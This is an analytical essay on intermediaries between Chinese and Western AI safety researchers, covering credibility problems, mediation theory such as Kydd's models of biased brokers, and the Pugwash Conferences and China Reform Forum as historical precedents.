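# Intermediaries between Chinese and Western AI safety researchers: credibility, political risk and results

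## The intermediaries and the problem of being trusted by two rivals

Intermediaries are the organisations and people who arrange or carry communication between Chinese and Western AI safety researchers. AI safety research deals with the serious harm that advanced AI systems could cause, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable systems, and both governments treat AI as a contest. A researcher in one country who wants to know how seriously the other takes these dangers often has to ask an intermediary.

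In October 2026, staff from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) relays Politico's account of the trip. Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, recalled that American researchers most wanted to know whether China would consider slowing its development of advanced AI if the United States did the same, and how worried Chinese companies and researchers really were.

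An official in Washington could fear that the visitors at such a meeting might learn things such as what OpenAI's staff are working on and which of them favour a slowdown. The official could also fear that the visitors might persuade Americans that China is cautious, making them less willing to compete. An episode in Singapore had already added to the first worry. According to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times story, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos, a model the company had kept from public release because it was so good at finding software flaws. Anthropic refused. US officials told the Times they believed Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

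Beijing also has reasons for unease. Former US officials argued in July 2026 that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They were defending talks between governments, but a Chinese security officer could apply the same reasoning to a private briefing. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes an essay in which China's minister of state security listed a threat to the country's political regime among AI's six principal risks. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, he also wanted to keep US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The Chinese foreign ministry responded with talk of "fearmongering", according to *A global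 AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026). A Beijing organisation that discusses a slowdown inside an American AI company is therefore close to a position its own government has attacked.

### What intermediaries do

Much of an intermediary's work is choosing who meets whom. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, Concordia brought together the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the American scholar Alondra Nelson, the Chinese experts Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan, and Amandeep Singh Gill of the United Nations for its July 2026 safety forum in Shanghai. The choice of participants limits what anyone can learn from a meeting. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), a report by Concordia's own staff, found that foreign policy and military experts dominated the dialogues between China and the West, with fewer scientists and company representatives.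 It counted eight such dialogues devoted to AI since 2022, only two of which dealt mainly with the safety of the most advanced systems.

Intermediaries also translate, which is hard because a key Chinese term has no exact English equivalent. English separates AI "safety", which means protecting against accidents, misuse and other broad harm from AI, from AI "security", which means protecting the AI system itself against attack. Zhou, Ng and Tse explain that the Chinese term, *rengong zhineng anquan*, covers both. A translator who always writes "safety" will make Chinese policy look closer to Western concerns than it is. For example, China's first national standard on the security of generative AI, finalised in February 2024, mentions deception and self-replication as long-term risks, but its concrete requirements mostly concern the content of training data and of the model's answers. Zhou,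 Ng and Tse write "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear.

Intermediaries also host meetings, draft texts that both sides can sign, and brief people who did not attend. Concordia presented the 2023 edition of its report to more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In such briefings the intermediary acts as a source rather than a host, so its listeners have to decide how far to believe it.

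### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats sort such contacts by who takes part. Track I means talks between governments. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported. Days later, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced an official AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government agreed to slow anything down, according to SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

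Track 1.5 dialogues bring together private experts and officials attending in an unofficial capacity. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the format appeals to officials because they can depart from their talking points and try out an idea before it enters formal policy. In nuclear security, for example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, says its Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities brings together senior officials from the United States and other countries with outside specialists.

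Track II dialogues involve only private experts. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981 for unofficial contact between members of hostile groups. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023 to agree on joint statements, are an example.

The line between Track 1.5 and Track II is not sharp. *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* describes participants who range from people with no government ties, through private individuals very close to their governments, to serving officials "acting in their private capacity". The Singapore meeting where the think tank representative asked for Mythos was formally Track II, but if US officials were right that Beijing had approved the request, at least one participant was acting on something like instructions.

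Neither Track 1.5 nor Track II dialogues can bind a government. Their results reach officials through what USIP's experts call transfer mechanisms, such as confidential briefings, memos, opinion articles, or participants who report back to a ministry. USIP considers these dialogues most successful when they have some such link to formal policy. Critics worry about this link because it is hard to tell whether a participant who reports to a ministry is promoting peace or spying.

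### Where the organisations sit

The organisations differ most usefully in where they sit, since that decides whose laws they live under and whose goodwill they need.

Concordia is the main example of an intermediary based in China. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank that hosted the Singapore meeting, is one of the intermediaries based in the West.

Other talks take place in third countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, according to DailyAI. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation firm that specialises in the Middle East and North Africa, organised the meetings. Singapore's government runs an AI conference, SCAI, to which Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, has contributed twice (SCAI, *Brian TSE*, 2023; SCAI, *Brian TSE*, 2025). Singapore also attracts Western groups. FAR.AI,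 a US nonprofit that does technical safety research, has opened an office there and has worked with the country's cybersecurity agency (FutureCIO, 2026).

State backing is most obvious in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of leading Chinese institutions. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces its origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who grew concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s. Its members launched it at the Paris AI summit in early 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, which is also an intermediary.

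| Organisation or forum | Base | Founded or first active | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Beijing | Active by 2023 | Reports, briefings and forums on AI safety |
| Carnegie Endowment | Washington | 1910 | Policy research; hosts Track II meetings |
| IDAIS | Venue changes | 2023 | Joint statements by senior scientists |
| Shaikh Group's AI talks | Geneva | 2023 | Closed meetings of companies and experts |
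| Singapore Conference on AI | Singapore | 2023 | Government-run expert conference |
| CnAISDA | China | 2025 | Represents Chinese institutions abroad; hosts safety sessions |

Some intermediaries fit two categories. The International Research Network on AI Development and Governance began in 2025 at a conference of a science alliance for China's Belt and Road region. Liu Chao Lab reported that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-chaired the inauguration.

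### The two-sided problem

An intermediary is useful only if it has access, and in China access depends on good standing with Chinese institutions. Concordia is deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. A post like this lets an organisation hear how Chinese regulators and companies talk about risk among themselves, which people at OpenAI or Brookings want to know. It is also the first thing a suspicious American would point to. Concordia states that no government or political group funds it or is affiliated with it. Even if that is true, suspicion may remain, because an organisation that takes no money from a government can still depend on its goodwill.

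Western ties raise the same doubt in China. Tse wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter, the company's statement of principles, and presented research at DeepMind, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. Ng once worked with the Peking University scholar Wang Jisi and has since helped write an international scientific report on AI safety that 30 countries support, according to Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*. This experience helps them gain access in San Francisco or Oxford, but its value in Beijing is less certain. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote in a widely read September 2026 post that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone (partly translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). One researcher's post cannot represent the views of a whole country, and Liu was criticizing the companies, not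 the people who visit them. But an intermediary who brings OpenAI's questions to Beijing will meet people who share his view.

In July 2026, Chinese technology firms would not meet a group of advisers to the US Congress, Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*. The group arrived just as the United States was accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. The episode is only indirect evidence of how Chinese firms would receive private researchers, but it suggests that a dispute between governments can quickly make firms unwilling to meet people who had no part in it.

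The two doubts are hard to resolve together because the obvious way to ease one makes the other worse. An intermediary could reassure Washington by publicly criticising Beijing, but it might then lose the invitations that made it worth listening to. If it moved closer to Chinese ministries, it would learn more, but Americans would believe less of what it reported.

### Three different charges

Critics of intermediaries often conflate three charges that need separate evidence: that the intermediary is a covert agent, that a government is using it without its knowledge, and that it is honest but mistaken.

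A covert agent works under a government's direction and hides the fact. Proving this requires evidence of control, such as instructions, concealed payments or a secret duty to report, and secrecy alone is not enough. When news of the Geneva talks came out in January 2024, The Virginia Star covered them in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024). The participants had kept the meetings confidential, as people in Track II talks usually do so that they can speak freely. The Shaikh Group's founder, Salman Shaikh, then spoke about them on the record to the Financial Times and described the aim as drawing attention to the risks and opportunities of widely deployed AI. "Covertly" accurately describes the lack of publicity, but it invites readers to suspect hidden control.

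An intermediary can also serve a government's purposes in good faith. On the US officials' reading of the Singapore episode, Beijing used a meeting that Carnegie, an American think tank, had organised for other reasons, and Carnegie need not have known. Chinese institutions can likewise accuse their own scientists of helping Washington to map China's weaknesses while believing they are only discussing safety. Evidence of an intermediary's honesty does not rebut such a charge, which has to be judged by who picked the participants, what they asked for and what they took away.

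Honest error is probably the most common of the three. An intermediary hears from the people who agree to talk to it, and they may not resemble the people who make decisions. In 2024, Zhou, Ng and Tse described the Chinese experts who had agreed with foreign scholars on "red lines", things AI must never be able or allowed to do, as a small but influential group. A reader who overlooked how small the group was would have expected the foreign ministry to respond more warmly to the slowdown proposals of 2026 than it did. Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Chinese AI experts also rejected the calls by the heads of the two companies in December. Their rejection still doesn't quite answer the American researchers' question to Ng, which was what China would do if the United States slowed down too, because Washington has not offered to do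 so.

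## When an intermediary's report is worth believing

The American researchers who questioned Ng wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did. They would learn little if a Chinese official said yes, because a government that meant to keep such a bargain and one that meant to cheat would both want the Americans to hold back, so both would give the same assurance. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves, for a simple game of trust, that cheap talk carries no information when every kind of sender wants more cooperation from the receiver. A message does carry some information if different kinds of sender lose slightly different amounts by sending it.

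An intermediary can usefully inform a listener only if it knows something the listener doesn't and has a reason to report it truthfully. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built two models of why an intermediary would be truthful, and reached different conclusions about whether it should take sides.

### Reporting on resolve

Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) considers two rivals dividing something they both want. The first would rather keep the current division than fight. The second might prefer to fight, depending on how much a war would hurt it, which only the second knows. The first makes an offer, and the second either accepts it or fights. A more generous offer leaves the first rival with less but makes war less likely.

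Before the offer, an intermediary receives a hint about the second rival's costs and reports to the first rival. Suppose the hint suggests that the second rival is weak. If the intermediary says so and the first rival believes it, the offer shrinks, and war follows if the hint was wrong and the offer is too small. If the intermediary lies and describes a determined opponent, the offer grows and war becomes less likely. With Kydd's illustrative numbers, where the hint is right 60% of the time, his formulas give a 20% chance of war after the truth and about 3% after the lie. An intermediary who cares only about peace will therefore always describe a determined opponent, and the first rival, knowing this, ignores the report.

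Kydd's remedy is an intermediary biased towards the listener. If the intermediary also wants the first rival to keep a large share, it has no reason to recommend a needless concession, so the first rival can believe it when it says a concession is needed. But the bias has to be moderate. In the same illustration, the intermediary must value the first rival's share about 0.8 to 1.4 times as much as that rival does. An intermediary that values the share less exaggerates the opponent's resolve, and one that values it more conceals that resolve.

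Kydd illustrates the point with two wars. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig's sympathies were with Britain and Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms, and Kydd attributes this to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia. He also cites a scholar who doubts that Russia still shared Serbia's aims by then, which makes the second case weaker evidence.

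### Vouching for goodwill

Ng's listeners were asking whether China would reciprocate American restraint or exploit it, which is a question about goodwill more than resolve. Kydd addressed this kind of problem in a working paper, *The Honest Broker* (2005), and a published article, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006).

In the working paper's game, each side chooses whether to cooperate. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each side and mutual refusal is worth 0. If only one side cooperates, it loses *a* and the other side gains *b*. If *b* is above 1, a side gains more by exploiting the other's cooperation than by returning it, so it always refuses. If *b* is 1 or less, its choice depends on θ, its estimate of the probability that the other side will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth θ − (1 − θ)*a* on average, and refusing is worth θ*b*. Reassurance raises θ, which makes cooperation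 more likely.

An intermediary that wants only mutual cooperation always improves the chances of it by vouching for both sides, whatever its private evidence of their past behaviour. It therefore reports goodwill whether or not any exists, so its reports carry no information. An organisation founded to promote cooperation on AI safety may be suspected of this even if its staff are honest. For both sides to believe it in a single round, an intermediary must prefer no deal to a deal that one side exploits. Kydd finds that this requires an intermediary that favours a moderate outcome and is not too averse to conflict.

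Unlike in Kydd's 2003 model, bias does harm here. An intermediary that favoured the United States could honestly warn Americans about China, because it would not want them exploited, but it could not credibly reassure the Chinese about the United States, because it would gain if they trusted too much. In the 2003 model, the intermediary had to convince only one side, and Kydd had not yet considered one that preferred a middle outcome.

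*Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Rauchhaus, 2006) found, in both a model and data on past disputes, that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. It defines impartiality differently from Kydd's 2003 paper, whose result it appears to contradict. Rauchhaus calls a mediator impartial if its preferred outcome lies between the settlements on offer, whereas Kydd's unbiased mediator did not care which settlement the parties chose. According to Kydd, both papers found that a mediator who wants only peace is ineffective.

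### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An American listener believes there is a 30% chance that China would reciprocate restraint. Restraint gains the United States 2 if China reciprocates and loses it 3 if China does not, and carrying on as before is worth 0. If the chance of reciprocation is *q*, restraint is worth 2*q* − 3(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above 60%.

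An intermediary then reports that China has goodwill. How much the listener should change their belief depends on how likely the intermediary would be to say this if it were true (*T*) and if it were false (*F*). Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the listener's probability of goodwill goes from 0.3 to 0.3*T* / (0.3*T* + 0.7*F*).

| Intermediary | *T* | *F* | Belief after the report | Value of restraint |
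|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports goodwill | 100% | 100% | 30% | −1.5 |
| Often mistaken or misleading | 90% | 30% | 56% | −0.2 |
| Seldom mistaken or misleading | 90% | 10% | 79% | +1.0 |

The second intermediary has some credibility, since its report nearly doubles the listener's belief, but the listener should still decline. A report of goodwill must be more than 3.5 times as likely when goodwill exists as when it does not to raise the listener's belief from 30% to above 60%. An intermediary that detects 90% of real goodwill can therefore give false assurances in at most about a quarter of the cases where there is none.

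### What makes a report informative

Listeners can rarely observe *T* and *F*, so they must infer them from other evidence. The models suggest four tests: whether the intermediary publishes unwelcome findings, whether others can check its sources, whether it has a reputation to lose, and whether it is independent of those who gain from its message.

An intermediary's reports of goodwill are more informative if it sometimes reports bad news too. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser tells a leader something that a neutral adviser's cannot. By this reasoning, criticism of Chinese AI companies is more informative from an organisation that needs their goodwill than from a hawkish think tank in Washington, and praise is more informative from the think tank. Concordia AI's unflattering findings on safety therefore count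 in its favour. Such findings are strong evidence of credibility only if they could offend someone the intermediary depends on, and repeating a criticism that Chinese regulators already make in public carries little risk of that.

The test can also backfire if intermediaries know that listeners apply it. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who wants the same things as the listener but fears looking biased. Such advisers have a reason to lie, and if they care enough about their reputation, they convey no information. An intermediary that critics accuse of favouring China might leave out true good news about Chinese safety work. In the example, if *T* fell to 30% while *F* stayed at 10%, a report of goodwill would raise the listener's belief only to 56%.

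Checkable sources matter because an intermediary may know only what the two sides tell it. Kydd's models assume that the intermediary has information of its own. Fey and Ramsay (2010) removed that assumption in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* In their example, one country makes a demand of another, whose losses from fighting are equally likely to be low or high. The first country doesn't know which, so it does best by making the larger demand and accepting a 50% chance of war. An intermediary could prevent the war by learning which is true and passing it on, but a country facing high losses would claim low ones to get the smaller demand, just as it would in direct talks. Fey and Ramsay prove that in crisis bargaining of this kind, an intermediary with no information of its own achieves nothing that direct talks could not, whatever its bias.

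Fey and Ramsay also cite estimates by the political scientist Savun that mediation succeeds 1.4% of the time when the mediator has no independent information and 39.7% of the time when it has a lot. They note that their proof doesn't cover some games where the parties gain by coordinating. Mediation can help in those games, and talks about preventing AI accidents may partly resemble them. Still, their reasoning separates reports that outsiders can check from reports of private intentions. Anyone who reads Chinese can check what an intermediary tells OpenAI about the requirements of a Chinese safety standard. But if the intermediary says that China's leaders would match an American slowdown, the people who know whether that is true may have reasons to misstate it.

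The ties that make an intermediary suspect are often also the source of good information. Savun measured a mediator's information by its diplomatic presence, trade and alliances with the parties. Kydd argues that Haig could judge British resolve because of his long association with British officials, which probably also made him partial to them. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader choosing between an aligned but less informed adviser and a better informed but more biased one. The leader's best choice can change more than once as the second adviser's bias grows. Close links to Chinese institutions are therefore a reason to examine an intermediary's reports more carefully, but not to ignore them.

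Concern for its reputation can keep a mildly biased intermediary honest. In the repeated version of Kydd's game, the parties never again hire an intermediary who vouched for a side that then cheated, so the prospect of future work can outweigh the bias unless the intermediary gains too much from one side's success. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies risk more by lying because the press there is more likely to expose them. That favours intermediaries based in the West, although Concordia faces some of the same scrutiny. Politico, for example, covered its visit to San Francisco.

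Intermediaries face this penalty for false reassurance but not for false alarms. An intermediary in Kydd's game that warns against both sides is certain to keep its job, because it has vouched for nobody. An analyst who tells Washington that China would cheat on any slowdown also risks little, because the United States is then unlikely to offer one and the prediction goes untested. A favourable prediction also goes untested if Washington ignores it. Listeners can learn more from an intermediary's record on smaller claims that can soon be checked, such as whether a Chinese company will publish its safety tests or attend a meeting.

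Judging an intermediary's independence means considering everyone who gains from its message, not only the Chinese state. A Western donor who wants cooperation on AI gives the intermediary it funds a reason to report goodwill, while a donor who wants tougher export controls gives it a reason to report the opposite.

### Why disclosing funding is not enough

When an intermediary discloses who pays for a report, listeners can consider what the payer wants and raise their estimate of *F* if necessary, but it is hard to know by how much. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people generally discount advice too little even when they know of the adviser's conflict of interest. They also found that disclosure can make the advice worse, because advisers feel justified in exaggerating and expect listeners to discount what they say.

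In the invented example, a listener might first assume that *F* is 10%, then raise it to 20% after learning who funds the intermediary. If *F* is actually 30%, the listener will put the probability of Chinese goodwill at 66% and choose restraint. The correct probability is 56%, which would have led the listener to decline.

Later experiments give conflicting evidence on how serious the problem is. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory settings where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. People who work for years to bring two countries together are more likely to be biased without knowing it than to lie. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers a reason to overstate the value of a jar of coins. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can worsen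 bias and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Few organisations can brief an American company on Chinese AI safety from the inside, so competition offers listeners little protection here. A statement of funding also leaves out non-financial dependence, such as needing an invitation to next year's forum.

### Where the models fall short

Kydd's intermediary speaks to each side privately, whereas a real one also publishes reports that Chinese officials, American officials, companies and donors all read. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a second audience can make a speaker more or less honest. Suppose an intermediary wants Americans to think Chinese safety work is strong, so that they will cooperate, and wants Chinese regulators to think it is weak, so that they will tighten the rules. Neither audience could trust a private briefing, but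 both might believe a single public report, because any exaggeration that helped with one would hurt with the other.

Speaking in public can also make a statement less informative. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that public statements at a summit might become empty posturing because each leader is playing to an audience at home. An intermediary might tell a small group frankly about a Chinese laboratory's failings and then publish something bland. American readers could take the bland version as a cover-up, while those at the briefing understood that it was bland so the intermediary could keep access. Listeners who can compare the two versions learn something from the differences, but the private version isn't necessarily honest, since nobody outside the room can challenge it.

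Intermediaries can also be misled. In Kydd's models the intermediary's evidence is sometimes wrong, but never because someone has deliberately falsified it. A real host can choose which laboratories a visitor sees and which officials attend dinner. If hosts stage convincing signs of goodwill in 30% of the cases where there is none, an intermediary that faithfully reports what it saw has an *F* of 30%, the same as one that lies that often. Foreign guests of the China Reform Forum, a dialogue body used to mislead them, were in this position. A good record gives only partial protection, because a host planning to deceive an intermediary about something important has good reason to tell it the truth about smaller matters first.

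## Two precedents: the Pugwash Conferences and the China Reform Forum

Two earlier channels between Western experts and Communist states support opposite conclusions about the value of intermediaries. From 1957 the Pugwash Conferences brought Soviet and Western scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons, and some historians believe the meetings helped to produce arms control treaties. The Australian analyst Alex Joske argues that China's intelligence service controlled the China Reform Forum, a think tank, and used it to mislead the foreign scholars and officials who dealt with it in the 2000s.

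### The Senate's case against Pugwash

In 1955 a manifesto by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists did so in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a rich industrialist who openly favoured friendship with the Soviet Union, paid for the meeting. The scientists were supposed to speak for themselves, not for their governments.

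The staff of the US Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated Communist influence, published a 139-page analysis, *Pugwash conferences* (1961). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reprinted its 15 conclusions in a newsletter. The staff alleged that the Soviet delegates were disciplined party representatives, had far more political and diplomatic experience than the Americans, and used the meetings to discredit American nuclear policy and put pressure on Washington. They accused the American scientists of naivety, not treason, saying the Americans had no clear idea how the Communist movement operated in science.

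Much of the staff's evidence concerned who supported the conferences: Eaton's money and sympathies, a French Communist among the founders, and warm coverage in the Communist press. The staff also complained of secrecy, because the full proceedings had gone to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but had not been published in the United States. The historian Paul Rubinson, in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), attributes the analysis to Senator Thomas Dodd and says its sources were merely favourable articles in left-wing papers such as *The Daily Worker*.

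Favourable articles are weak evidence, because Communist papers would have praised the meetings whether the meetings helped only Moscow or both sides. The charge about Eaton was also becoming outdated. By 1960 the committee that ran Pugwash was raising most of its money elsewhere and had refused even secretarial help from him for its next conference, according to another FAS newsletter. The American group still recorded $1,200 from him in 1962.

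The staff were right, however, about Soviet control. Fabian Lüscher, another historian in Kraft and Sachse, used Moscow archives to show how it worked. The Communist Party's leadership approved all four members of the 1957 delegation. One of them, Vladimir Pavlichenko, came as a translator and aide but also monitored the meeting for the KGB. Delegates to the second conference, in 1958, received twelve pages of instructions covering almost every turn the discussion might take. Later instructions were to condemn American and British actions in the Middle East and to dismiss Western worries about how to verify a nuclear test ban.

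The analysis did Pugwash little immediate harm. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had attended the conferences. Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, was more nervous. The subcommittee's staff published a second analysis, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited*, in 1964. That September, the White House declined to send the conference a greeting after a State Department official mentioned criticism in Congress. According to Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse, Johnson feared he would be "destroyed" if Dodd attacked him as weak on communism.

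The American scientists also had to fear being accused of serving their own government. In 1967 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly funded a wide range of private organisations. Rubinson found that Bernard Feld, who led the American group, seemed more worried by this than by claims that Pugwash served Soviet propaganda. Feld had some reason to worry about American influence, because the State Department was discreetly briefing American participants before conferences and had considered cutting off funds if the statements issued afterwards remained hostile to the West.

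### The historians' case for Pugwash

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that networks of scientists and doctors influenced Soviet arms control policy, disagreeing with observers who thought these networks had negligible influence. One of his main examples is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles.

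American scientists had come to believe that such defences made war more likely. If one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles to get through. Each side would also have a reason to strike first in a crisis, because its defences might stop the few missiles the other side had left, even if they could not stop a full attack. Evangelista recalls in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that the Soviet scientists at Pugwash did not accept this reasoning at first, and that their American colleagues worked hard to persuade them. In his account, some of the Soviet scientists changed their minds after repeated meetings and took the argument to Soviet leaders.

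Lüscher's archival evidence confirms that such a route existed. In 1958 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested unofficial talks between small groups of American and Soviet scientists. Aleksandr Topchiev, the chemist who led the Soviet delegation, put the idea to Khrushchev with the support of the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme. The party leadership approved it within weeks. The talks began in Moscow in 1960 and grew into a regular study group on disarmament.

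Topchiev added his own judgments to what he passed on. In 1959 he forwarded a paper in which Szilard defended a balance of terror between the superpowers, which contradicted the official Soviet demand for complete disarmament. Topchiev told the party's Central Committee that the paper was cynical and advised against publishing it, partly because the Soviet press would have to attack it and so offend a useful contact. Soviet leaders still learned what an influential American scientist thought, along with Topchiev's hostile summary.

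It is harder to show that such messages changed policy. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the conferences' privacy among the obstacles to research. Few records survive of what Soviet scientists told their leaders about missile defence. Those leaders also had other reasons to sign the 1972 treaty. They wanted an agreement with Washington, their own defences had performed poorly, and American officials were making the same strategic argument in the formal negotiations.

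The most generous assessment came from Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet group. In a 1972 report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, he credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the treaties on nuclear testing, nuclear proliferation and missile defence, according to a presentation at ICTP, a physics centre in Trieste. Evangelista found the report valuable but notes that Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support.

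Soviet delegates had the same motive when they reported on individual meetings. Lüscher explains that they had to prove to the party that they had defended its policies. The public statement from the 1960 Moscow conference described the discussions as cordial, while the delegation's confidential report described American accusations from the start. Given that motive, the confidential report is not necessarily the more accurate one, and historians who rely on it may overestimate how closely the scientists kept to their instructions.

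There is good evidence that Pugwash brought ideas to people with power, but weaker evidence that the treaties depended on it. Evangelista himself, commenting on the chapters in Kraft and Sachse, remarks that many of them contain curiously little about Pugwash's effect on war and peace.

### Joske's case against the China Reform Forum

Joske once worked at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra with government funding, according to USCC's *Alex Joske Bio* (2023). His book *Spies and Lies* (2022) describes decades of foreign influence operations by the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Part of that history concerns the phrase "peaceful rise". In November 2003 Zheng Bijian, a Communist Party official who chaired the China Reform Forum, said in a widely circulated speech that China would grow powerful without threatening other countries.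 The former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger called the idea a "quasi-official policy statement".

Joske concludes that the ministry controlled the Forum and had picked Zheng as its latest figurehead. His book draws on interviews with defectors and intelligence officers, classified Chinese documents and public records. *How Spies Spread the Myth of China's Peaceful Rise*, a review of the book in The National Interest, singles out the address the Forum gave in its government registration as evidence of the link. Readers can check an address more easily than an unnamed officer's word, so the registration is useful support for the claim of control.

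Joske also believes the ministry's operation worked. In *Spies and Lies*, a 2023 interview in The Diplomat, he pointed to the US policy of encouraging China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international order, which he said American officials had introduced partly in response to their dealings with the Forum.

That conclusion combines three claims: that the ministry controlled the Forum, that "peaceful rise" was false, and that the slogan changed American policy. The registration address is relevant only to the first. Joske acknowledged to The Diplomat that some scholars and policymakers still dispute the second, and think China sincerely intended a peaceful rise until Xi Jinping came to power in 2012. An intelligence service can spread a true message when doing so serves its interests. A listener who learned that the ministry was behind the speech should have given the speech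 little weight, but could not have concluded from this alone that China was planning the opposite.

A reviewer for Lawfare questioned the third claim. He was impressed by Joske's details about the origin of the phrase, and he agreed that Washington had kept engaging with China for too long. But he doubted that the policy would have ended sooner without the ministry's efforts. American companies wanted access to the Chinese market, and many officials already hoped that trade would make China more cooperative. Because the Forum told them something they were inclined to believe, its influence is hard to separate from that of the companies and officials themselves.

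### United front work

Critics of contact with China often speak of "united front" work, which is broader than espionage. The term refers to the Communist Party's efforts to win support from people outside it, or at least to stop them from opposing it. These people include business owners, religious leaders, ethnic minorities and scientists in China, as well as Chinese communities and influential foreigners abroad. The party's United Front Work Department coordinates much of it, and other party and state organisations take part.

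Many of the methods are open and legal, such as conferences, honorary posts, paid visits and seats on advisory bodies. Others are covert, and intelligence officers can use the same events as cover. The Cipher Brief's review of Joske's book says that China tends to target influential individuals through go-betweens, whereas Russian operations are better known for targeting whole populations.

An invitation from a united front organisation is therefore a reason to ask what the host wants, but it does not show that the guest, or even the Chinese scientist they meet, takes orders from an intelligence service. Prominent Chinese scientists can hardly avoid such organisations, so a link to one is weak evidence for the accusations that critics of AI dialogues made in 2026.

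### What an outsider could have seen

Western participants in both cases could see that a Communist state backed the people they were meeting. The Soviet Academy of Sciences openly chose the Pugwash delegates. At the 1958 conference in Austria, Topchiev read out a telegram from Khrushchev, and some Western scientists took it as proof that the delegates merely repeated their government's position. Zheng was a party official, and Kissinger valued his speech for that reason. Because the state controlled both the useful channel and the allegedly deceptive one, outsiders could not use state control to tell them apart. Pugwash probably even needed it to succeed, because Khrushchev would have had little reason to consider proposals from a scientist the party did not trust.

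The links to intelligence services were harder to see, and an outsider who knew only that intelligence officers were involved might also have been misled into treating the two cases alike. Pavlichenko's presence meant that the KGB was watching the Pugwash delegates, but it did not stop Topchiev from taking Szilard's proposal to Khrushchev. According to Joske, the Ministry of State Security had a much larger role in the China Reform Forum, since it controlled the organisation.

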